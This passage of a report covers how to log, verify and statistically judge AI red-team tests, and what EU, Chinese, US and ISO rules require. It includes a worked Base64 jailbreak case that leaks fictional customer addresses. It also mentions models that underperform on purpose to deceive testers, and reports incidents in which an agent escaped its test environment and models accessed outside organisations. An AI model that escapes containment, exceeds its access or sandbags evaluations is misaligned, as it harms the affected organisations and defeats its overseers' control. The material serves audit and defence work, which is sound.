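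Kaur designed the template for tests that found nothing. A report of a working jailbreak also needs the exact prompt, the number of reruns and the success criterion.

### Standards for logs of deployed systems

ISO/IEC 24970, a forthcoming international standard, covers event logging in AI systems and is meant to be used with a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on the draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025) between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had reached the final-draft stage by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Germany's standards body, DIN, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still refers to the European version as a final draft. A related European standard for organisations that put AI systems on the market opened for comment on 28 May 2026 (iTeh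 Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). Anyone citing either standard in a contract should first check whether the final text has been published.

Unlike a test log, a log of a system in use contains whatever users happened to send. It has no planned number of trials and usually no verdict on each response, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from it. It can show whether people have tried a known jailbreak on the live service, which a test log cannot. A company with excellent logs of its live service could still have no record of its red-team test.

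### Hashes, signatures and attested execution

An auditor who receives a log months after a test needs some assurance that nobody has altered it. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any size into a short code. If one character of the file changes, the code changes too, and no one has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 code. The code is useful only if the auditor obtains it before anyone has a reason to change the file.

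For a series of runs, the tester can link the codes. If r_i is the record of run i, its code is

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} followed by r_i)

Each code depends on its own record and all earlier ones, so deleting or editing run 12 changes h_12 and every code after it. If the tester sends the latest code to the auditor each evening, the auditor can detect any later change to that day's runs.

A digital signature is made from a particular file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A trusted time stamp is an independent service's signature on the file's hash and the current time. The clock on the tester's computer is a poor substitute because the tester can set it to any date.

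None of this ties a response to a particular model, since a tester could run a safer model and write the name of the riskier one in the log. Attested execution addresses that problem. A processor loads the test software into a protected area of memory, computes a hash of it, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the software also hashes the model's weights, the prompts and the responses, the signed statement can link all three. An outsider can then check, without seeing the weights, that the responses came from a particular model file.

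| Technique | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted time stamp | The file existed by a certain time | When the test took place, and whether the contents are true |
| Hash held by the auditor | Nobody has changed the file since the auditor received the hash | Whether someone changed it earlier |
| Linked hashes | Nobody has removed or altered a run in the series | Whether the tester left out a run from the start |
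| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file | Whether that person was honest or careful |
| Attested execution | Certain software and weights produced the responses | Whether the public service uses the same weights, filters and instructions |

Attested execution also depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer and on hardware that resists physical tampering, which is a limitation when the developer under audit owns the machine. Even an authentic log can contain weak attacks and wrong verdicts.

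### Plans and discarded runs

A tester can also mislead with authentic logs by choosing which ones to report. Suppose attacks on an assistant succeed 10 percent of the time. A single test of 50 attacks has an 11 percent chance of producing two successes or fewer. A developer who runs the test five times has a 45 percent chance of getting at least one result that good, and could publish only that result, with genuine hashes and signatures.

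Preregistration makes this harder. Under the International Network's definition, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and draft reports of the results, before setting up the model for testing. Kaur proposes that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. They would not have to reveal the attacks in advance. A time-stamped hash of the plan proves that it existed before the test, and the auditor can read the plan afterwards.

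Red-teamers can explore freely and register a plan only for the reruns that will measure the rate, so they do not have to plan an attack they have not yet invented. The network's guidance separates benchmark items in a similar way. Evaluators use two to five items for exploration, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest only for the final result.

The tester should keep every run, including crashes and false starts. Dubois and colleagues mention removing incomplete runs when preparing logs for analysis. That is reasonable for a working copy, but the tester should still keep the original logs, because the reason a run stopped may be related to its result. An agent that refuses at once finishes quickly, while an agent halfway through an attack may reach the token limit. In that case, removing the unfinished runs would lower the measured attack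 rate.

The software should also record each run's purpose label before the run starts. Otherwise, a tester could label an embarrassing final run as a debugging run afterwards.

An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the log with the provider's usage records. If the provider billed for 300 requests and the log contains 250, the tester has to explain the other 50. This works well for an outside red team, but much less well for a developer that tests its own model on its own servers, because the developer controls both sets of records.

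### Access to sensitive logs

Developers have good reasons not to publish their logs. A successful attack may have produced instructions for a weapon or a real person's address, and the assistant's standing instructions may be a trade secret. Publication can also spoil the prompts for later tests, because developers can train their models to refuse them. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. This can work in three tiers:

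- The public sees the plan, the non-confidential settings, the verdict on each trial under a coded prompt id, and the hashes.
- Auditors bound by confidentiality read the transcripts without the dangerous passages and personal details.
- A few approved people read everything, if necessary only on the developer's premises.

AISI and Anthropic used a similar arrangement for the July 2026 incident. Anyone can recompute the rate from the first tier alone. Checking whether a verdict was right requires access to the responses, so the public has to rely on the auditors for that. A developer that needs secrecy can limit who reads a log, but it should still keep one.

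Redacting a passage changes the file's hash, so an auditor can no longer match the redacted log to the original. The tester can avoid this by hashing each response separately before redacting any of them. The auditor can then verify the untouched responses, and an approved reader can verify the rest. Short entries, such as telephone numbers, need extra protection because someone could hash every possible value until one matched. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it prevents this, provided the string stays secret.

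Redaction can also remove the evidence. If a black bar covers an address in the model's output, the auditor cannot tell whether the address is real or the model invented it. Someone approved to read the unredacted output has to check the address against the customer records and sign a statement of the result. Red teams can avoid much of this difficulty by filling the test database with fictional customers.

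### The record of a finding that succeeded in 7 of 50 reruns

Suppose a red team tests a shop's customer-service assistant, using a database of fictional customers. After 180 failed prompts, a request encoded in Base64 makes the assistant disclose another customer's address. The team decides to measure how often this prompt works. A complete record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
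| Exploration | Transcripts of all 181 prompts, including the one that worked |
| Plan | 50 reruns in new conversations, with repeats only after server errors. The auditor received its hash before the first rerun |
| Target | Dated model version, provider, standing instructions, temperature 1.0, response limit, safeguards on |
| Environment | A copy of the customer database, which the software restored before each run |
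| Attack | The exact prompt, in encoded and plain form |
| Criterion | The response contains an address that matches another customer in the database |
| Debugging | 6 runs, with labels from before they started |
| Final runs | 53 requests, of which 50 produced responses and 3 produced server errors and no text |
| Judge | Version, instructions and verdicts. It flagged 9 responses |
| Human check | Two people read all 50 responses and found 7 leaks: 6 that the judge had flagged and 1 that it had missed |
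| Result | 7 of 50, or 14 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 5.8 to 26.7 percent |
| Integrity | Linked hashes of all runs, sent to the auditor that evening with the test leader's signature |

To recompute the rate, the auditor selects the runs labeled "final" and finds 53. The error messages show that three requests produced no response, and the plan allowed the team to repeat them, so 50 trials remain. If the team had lost those three responses, the auditors' rule for missing paperwork would count them as successes, and the rate would be 10 in 53, or 19 percent. Counting only the judge's verdicts would give 9 in 50, or 18 percent. The auditor can check the human readers' decisions by comparing the nine flagged responses and the missed one with the database.

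The attempt that revealed the jailbreak does not count towards the rate. The team chose this prompt because it had worked, so including that success would bias the estimate upwards, to 8 in 51.

To check the finding, the auditor restores the database, loads the recorded settings and sends the prompt 30 times. If the true success rate is 14 percent, the chance of at least one success is 99 percent. If the true rate is 5.8 percent, the lower end of the interval, the chance is 83 percent. Thirty failures would therefore be a reason to check whether the provider has changed the model, but they would not refute the original seven leaks, because the auditor already has those transcripts. The transcripts of the other 180 prompts show that the 14 percent rate applies to one prompt the team selected, not to its attacks in general.

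## What laws require of probabilistic test results

Lawmakers deal with the randomness of AI test results in two ways. China's security requirements set a sample size and a pass mark, while the European Union, California and New York leave developers to choose and justify their own thresholds.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), or if it serves a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A shop's customer-service assistant would usually belong to neither group, so the Act's testing rules for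 high-risk systems would not apply.

### Thresholds set before the test

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. Paragraph 8, as reproduced in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the metric might be the share of attacks in which hidden text in a CV changes the ranking, and the threshold might be 2 percent.

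Because the threshold must be "prior defined", a provider may not pick the 2 percent after seeing the result. But the provider does not have to file the threshold with anyone beforehand, so an auditor would still want a time-stamped plan. The Act also does not specify a figure, or whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or the true one. Suppose 5 of 300 independent attacks succeed. The measured rate is 1.7 percent, below the threshold, but the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3.5 percent. Without a decision rule like those testing laboratories must document, the provider can call this result a pass while a regulator calls it a failure.

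Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that systems perform "consistently" for their purpose. A test that sends each attack only once cannot show how consistently the system responds to it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses and change its outputs or behaviour, including through data poisoning and deceptive inputs. Article 13 requires the provider to state the tested levels in the instructions for use, but not the number of trials behind them. Much in these rules depends on what counts as "appropriate", and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* examines how to decide which controls qualify.

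Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to include the test procedures, the data, the metrics, and test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because the documentation must include every report, a provider that ran a test five times could not lawfully file only the best one. The annex does not define a test log, so a provider could argue that a table of scores is enough, but an auditor could not check the judge's verdicts from that table alone. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) tries to close such gaps by matching each legal requirement to specific checks, and describes the existing evidence as fragmented between organisations and disciplines.

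### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

None of these high-risk testing rules binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 15 and Annex IV, for sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
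| Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also let smaller companies file the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form, which certifiers must accept. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

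Under the new bans, a company may not sell a system built to produce such material. It also may not sell one whose design, without significant technical modification, makes that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless safeguards reliably prevent it. The text sets no rate at which an outcome counts as "reproducible" or at which safeguards count as working "reliably".

Suppose a tester obtains a forbidden image once in 200 attempts and then not at all in another 200. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, the second test would produce no such image 37 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the outcome is not reproducible. If "reproducible" meant exact replay, whether an outcome qualified would depend on the provider's server settings. Statistical reproduction fits the purpose of the ban better, but a court or the Commission would have to decide how often the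 outcome must recur.

### Adversarial testing and the Commission's powers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. This is the Act's clearest requirement for red-teaming, but it does not specify how many attacks to run or what maximum success rate is allowed.

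Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

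Two of the cases began with tests that went wrong. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office reportedly found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient before it sent them formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and what they had changed in their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

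*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal proceedings could open that month. The Commission has therefore used its power to demand information, but it has not yet issued a decision showing what it considers an adequate test.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as a test of that exemption. Even if the exemption applies to the incidents, a provider that sells the model must still document its adversarial testing under Article 55.

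When the European Commission tests a model itself, it can get much better access than an ordinary outside auditor. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, the source code, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can also set a minimum processing speed, which matters when a rare failure takes tens of thousands of runs to find. With the weights and the serving software, it could estimate failure rates and also replay individual responses exactly.

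The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. This keeps the provider from learning the test prompts and training the model to refuse them. It also means the provider's usage records can't be used to check for missing runs, so the Commission's testers have to keep a complete log of their own. Independent experts may run the tests, and the Commission considers any contracts they had with providers over at least the previous twelve months. The rules on evaluations do not specify how many trials to run.

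### What the Code of Practice requires of an evaluation

Most of the detail on testing is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

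Red-teaming is one of several methods that the chapter lists, along with benchmarks, simulations and model organisms (models with a planted fault). Appendix 3 requires the full evaluations before release to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test, and free of flaws in method that could undermine them.
- **External validity:** the results are a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.
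- **Reproducibility:** the same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them.

The glossary gives examples of how to show internal and external validity. For internal validity, they include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, reruns under different conditions, and close reading of the transcripts. People who label responses can work without seeing information that might bias them, or the developer can report how often they agree. For external validity, the developer can document how the test environment differs from the real world. The glossary says a developer "may" do these things, so a report without a power calculation does not automatically breach the Code.

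"Consistent" results need not be identical, but the Code does not specify how much they may differ. If one tester measures a success rate of 30 percent and another measures 22 percent, it is unclear whether the second has reproduced the first's result.

Appendix 3 is stricter about how much effort developers put into testing. They must use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out what the model can do, and must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. A developer that sent each prompt once would struggle to show that it had matched an attacker who can retry a thousand times. Developers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. If the case for release depends on safeguards, the tests must include jailbreaks and other attacks on them.

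The lighter checks that developers run during training do not have to follow Appendix 3, so an auditor who receives a result has to ask which kind of evaluation produced it.

### External evaluators and their reports

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to assess the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The other applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

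An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also needs expertise in the particular risk and adequate information security. The developer must give it enough access, time and computing power, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts and responses without permission. Like the Commission's power to switch off logging, this rule guards against the developer training the model on the test.

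Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, the scoring method and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a typical trial looked like, but seldom enough to check a low failure rate. If 5 percent of attacks succeeded, five random samples would contain no successful attack 77 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and at the same success rate, 59 would give it a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one successful attack.

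Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. The rule does not expressly require them to keep every transcript, but a developer that deleted its transcripts could not supply further samples of them.

Despite these provisions, regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself.

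### What the Code leaves unquantified

The Code sets no sample size, confidence level, statistical power, number of reruns or highest acceptable attack success rate. It does not specify how many attempts a tester should allow an attacker, or how to treat correlated prompts. It mentions disagreement between human labellers but not the error rates of AI judges. It lists model organisms but does not address how often the test procedure detects their faults.

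Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and add a safety margin for uncertainties, such as whether the tests brought out the model's full abilities. The margin resembles a laboratory's guard band, but the Code requires only that it be "appropriate". Developers may also express the final risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of as a probability.

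The glossary is more exact about attackers who steal a model's weights than about jailbreakers. It describes one class of thief as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If it also specified a jailbreaker's budget and number of attempts, red teams would know which success rate to measure.

To qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models, a new model must score no higher than the older one on every relevant benchmark of dangerous capability, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code sets no figure for "negligible". If the two models are equally capable and the developer uses five independent benchmarks, random variation alone would put the new model higher on at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. Developers would therefore almost never get the exemption under a strict reading of "negligible", but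 a loose reading could exempt a model that is somewhat more dangerous. The Code also calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin here, without specifying its size.

### China's sampling rules

China's figures come from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document on the security of generative AI services, and from its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" denotes a recommended standard, so the figures are not part of a statute. But 2023 rules require many generative AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the two documents describe what that assessment should contain.

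Both set a minimum of 1,000 sampled test questions and a pass rate of at least 90 percent. The main sampling rules in TC260-003 are:

| What the provider samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions on 31 security risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
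| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The listed risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also political content that the Chinese state forbids, so passing does not show that a model is safe by other countries' definitions. The sampling method can still be judged separately from the list of risks. It includes a limit on needless refusals, which most Western system cards lack, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

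### How often a borderline system passes

The 90 percent mark applies to the measured rate, with no allowance for sampling error. If the true pass rate is p and the 1,000 questions are independent trials, the system passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), for k from 900 to 1,000

The last column of the table below shows a stricter pass mark of 916 acceptable answers, the lowest at which a system with a true rate of exactly 90 percent passes no more than 5 percent of the time.

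| True pass rate | Chance of passing at 900 | Chance of passing at 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |

A system exactly at the limit passes about half the time, and one at 88 percent passes about 3 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 therefore separates good systems from bad ones reliably, except when the true rate is within about two points of the limit. Repeating the test and reporting only the best result makes it less reliable. If a system's true rate is 89 percent, a provider that does this with five independent tests has a 60 percent chance of passing.

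These figures assume the questions are drawn from a much larger population. If the claim covers only a bank of 2,000 questions, and the model always answers each one the same way, a sample of 1,000 includes half of them, so the sampling error is smaller. An 88 percent system would then pass only about 0.4 percent of the time, but the claim would not extend to questions outside the bank.

The smaller refusal test is less precise. A model that truly refuses 93 percent of the questions it should refuse has about a 10 percent chance of scoring at least 95 percent on a sample of 300.

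An average score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. TC260-003 requires as few as 20 questions for some of its 31 risks, in a bank of 2,000. A model that failed all 20 questions on one such risk would lose only one percentage point from its overall score.

The pass mark is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to a persistent attacker. A model with a 10 percent chance of giving an unacceptable answer to each question is at the pass mark, but someone who asks it the same question ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one such answer.

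### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies mainly to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test against those thresholds and use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much third parties were involved.

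A developer can satisfy that last duty by stating that no third party was involved. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, a sample size or a confidence interval, but it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that presented 520 failed attacks as proof that its model could never help with a weapon would be making a statistical error and would risk violating this prohibition.

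New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this requirement and brought the act close to California's law, which doesn't have one either. Those records would have been more useful to an auditor than another published framework. The act also does not require an outside audit of test results.

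### Fixed pass marks and open-ended duties

A fixed pass mark is easy to check. Two auditors who count 897 acceptable answers in 1,000 will both record a failure, and a small company knows in advance how much testing it has to pay for. Most of the weaknesses in the arithmetic are also easy to fix by raising the mark from 900 to 916, counting only the first registered test and setting a separate limit for each serious risk.

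Attackers who adapt are a harder problem for a fixed pass mark. A provider can train its model on the kinds of questions in the test bank, and the score will rise even if new attacks work as well as before. The defence MetaSecAlign scored well enough on a fixed benchmark to pass almost any such mark, but failed against an attack that searched for its weaknesses. The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques, so a developer relying on that defence would have to test it against the stronger attack once that attack became known.

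Open-ended duties also suit failures that are too rare to measure by sampling. Legislators could not usefully require a 99.9999 percent pass rate on tests of whether a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, because demonstrating that rate at 95 percent confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. The Code lets a developer combine tests with other evidence about such risks.

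Under the EU rules, an auditor has no fixed threshold to apply. Suppose a developer runs 50 independent attacks, none succeeds, and the developer reports the risk as acceptable. The upper bound on the success rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 5.8 percent. To establish a breach, the AI Office would have to argue that 50 was not "large enough" and that the margin was not "appropriate". The developer chose both and knows the model better than the AI Office does. A Chinese regulator would only have to show that the developer ran fewer than the required 1,000 tests.

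A regulator could combine the two by specifying how developers count and report results while leaving the choice of attacks open. It could require developers to state what counts as one trial, run a minimum number of independent trials for each risk, report a confidence bound, and register a decision rule before the test. These requirements would still apply when someone invents a new jailbreak. The EU allows for such detail in technical standards, and the 2026 amendments require the Commission to request further standards for high-risk systems without undue delay.

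## What AI standards and certification schemes require

Most laws on AI testing leave the details to technical standards, and the best-known standards leave the numerical details to the tester. Some are management standards, which set rules for how an organisation runs its AI work, and others are test standards, which set rules for examining a system. A company can fully meet a management standard and still sell an assistant that leaks data in a third of attacks.

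### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its AI work. ISO describes it as the first international standard of this kind, open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to DQS, a certification body, the certifier audits the management system in two stages, issues a certificate if it conforms, and then returns for periodic surveillance.

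Suppose a shop's procedure requires a red-team test before each release of its customer-service assistant. The auditor picks several releases and asks for the test reports. One report shows that 30 percent of attacks succeeded and that a manager accepted the risk for reasons the shop's policy allows. The auditor has no objection, because the shop followed its procedure. Another release has no report, which is a nonconformity even if that version would have resisted every attack.

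The certificate therefore contains no statement about an attack success rate. *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, from the certifier ERM CVS, explains that certification shows a conforming management system was in place at the time of the audit but does not guarantee particular results from the AI.

A certificate's scope can also be narrow. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger one. The certificate held by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the services it covers, and AWS warns customers that they do not become certified by building on those services. A buyer therefore has to check that the certificate covers the product.

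Red-team results still matter in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because the standard, like ISO's other management standards, requires the organisation to choose measurement methods that give valid results. An auditor could object to a procedure that resends a jailbreak once after a repair and treats one refusal as proof that the repair worked. But the standard does not specify a number of reruns, so the auditor would need to know some statistics to raise this objection.

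### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI requirements to the general standard for certifiers, and ISO/IEC (2025) presents it as a way to make audits consistent and credible. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the audit team to know AI methods and tools, the relevant law and the client's business, among other things. No one person has to know all of it, because the certifier can put together a team whose members cover the relevant technical areas, such as language processing or fraud detection.

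To prevent conflicts of interest, the draft bars a certifier from advising its 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not recommend specific solutions for clients' AI systems or carry out their internal audits under another name, such as "inspection" or "assessment". A certifier that red-teamed a client's assistant and then suggested how to fix it would break these rules.

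ISO/IEC 42006 does not set how much testing a model needs. Its annex on audit time starts from the number of people who work on the organisation's AI, then adjusts for other factors. Before those adjustments, a start-up with 20 engineers and ten million users would get a shorter audit than a bank with 300 AI staff. The standard's published contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes a clause on sampling, but it covers an organisation's sites, not a model's responses.

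The draft does allow a product certification scheme to use a 42001 management certificate "to avoid double tests". This is sensible for shared matters such as staff training or record-keeping, but it would be a mistake for the attack success rate, because nobody measured that rate for the 42001 certificate.

### The red-teaming part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series

The standards for tests are less advanced than the standards for management. ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing AI, and these four parts are the most relevant:

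| Part | Subject | Listed stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft technical specification |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved work item |
| 8 | Quality assessment of systems that turn prompts into text | Approved work item, with a working draft |

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 explains how to apply an existing series on software testing to AI. According to ISO/IEC's (2025) summary, testers choose suitable test techniques based on a system's risks. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* lists part 3 as a draft.

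A red team would turn first to Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute, gives its registration date as 15 April 2025, and DIN lists it under an approved work item number, which indicates an early stage. The planned guidance covers definitions, risks and attack vectors, how to plan and carry out an assessment, and how to document and report the findings. Because it is meant for all types of AI, it may leave little room for the problems of language models, such as temperature, repeated attempts and unreliable judges.

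Part 8 deals with those models. BSI's proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, calls current assessment methods fragmented and inconsistent, and reports growing industry demand for a standard. It covers prompt-based red-teaming and benchmarks, but not attacks such as poisoning the training data. It would also include methods for analysing and interpreting results, which is what an auditor most needs.

However, the proposal rules out "specific quantitative technical details (e.g. minimum number of prompts)". One laboratory could therefore follow the standard with 50 independent attacks and another with 5,000. If no attack succeeded, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be 5.8 percent for the first and 0.06 percent for the second. The proposal also calls for comparable results, but readers could not compare these two unless each report stated its number of attacks and its upper bound.

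A standard can require testers to report the number of independent trials and the resulting confidence interval without prescribing a value for either. There is a fair argument for not setting a minimum number of trials, because a number that is adequate when testing for insults would be far too small when testing for help with weapons, and testers could reach any minimum with near-copies of one prompt.

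Parts 2, 3, 7 and 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. A contract that requires "testing to ISO/IEC 42119" therefore has to name the part and the edition, and for red-teaming it would currently refer to a draft.

### Standards for the EU's AI Act

Unlike other standards, a harmonised standard gives providers that follow it a presumption that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The drafts most relevant to red-teaming are prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. They could supply the decision rule that the Act omits, or they could repeat the word "appropriate" and leave providers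 without one.

ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, but this adoption does not create the presumption of conformity. EVS, Estonia's standards body, states that 42001 does not replace laws or regulations. A provider can use its 42001 certificate to show a regulator that it manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not that its high-risk system met a threshold set before the test.

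A third European body, ETSI, has published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, developers must test the security of an AI system before release, and operators are expected to test it again before they deploy it. The tests should include misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. ETSI also encourages the use of independent testers, which HackerOne has an interest in stressing because it sells red-teaming. HackerOne's summary describes testing under the standard as a continuing duty.

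### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, where software sends a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. In July, the international network of public AI evaluators was still citing the initial draft.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and asked readers which of its recommendations are established and which are still emerging.

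The draft concentrates on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right, since accuracy alone is not enough. A capability test can reasonably measure average performance, but reliability matters in red-teaming because an attacker may need only one bad run.

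NIST has since produced a companion on statistical models for evaluations, NIST AI 800-3, and a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Such an assessment can be more relevant to the company that ordered it, but it is harder to compare with another company's, so it does not lead towards a common pass mark.

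### Repeated trials without red-teaming

The July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. It tells evaluators to run several trials per test item, use a power calculation to choose the number of items where possible, check AI judges against human labels, and report results with standard errors or intervals. Its list of common problems includes results reported without standard errors or intervals, models that cheat, and servers that run a degraded version of the model.

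The network also warns that how evaluators combine repeated trials changes what the result measures. It suggests average scores for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and asks evaluators to state which method they used.

The document's scope excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. An auditor can still apply its rules on trials and intervals to red-team tests, but it does not explain what 3 leaks in 200 attacks show or whether that number is acceptable. The network also acknowledges that it does not know which of its practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

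Holding back 20 to 30 percent of the items for the final result, as the network advises, gives a red team a looser upper bound on the attack success rate. If it has 520 attack prompts and holds back a fifth, it has 104 for the final test. If none of those succeeds, the upper bound is 2.8 percent, compared with 0.57 percent if all 520 were used and none succeeded. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and puts more weight on the absolute size of each set, so a red team that wants a tight bound can write more prompts for the final test.

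### OWASP on rates and severity

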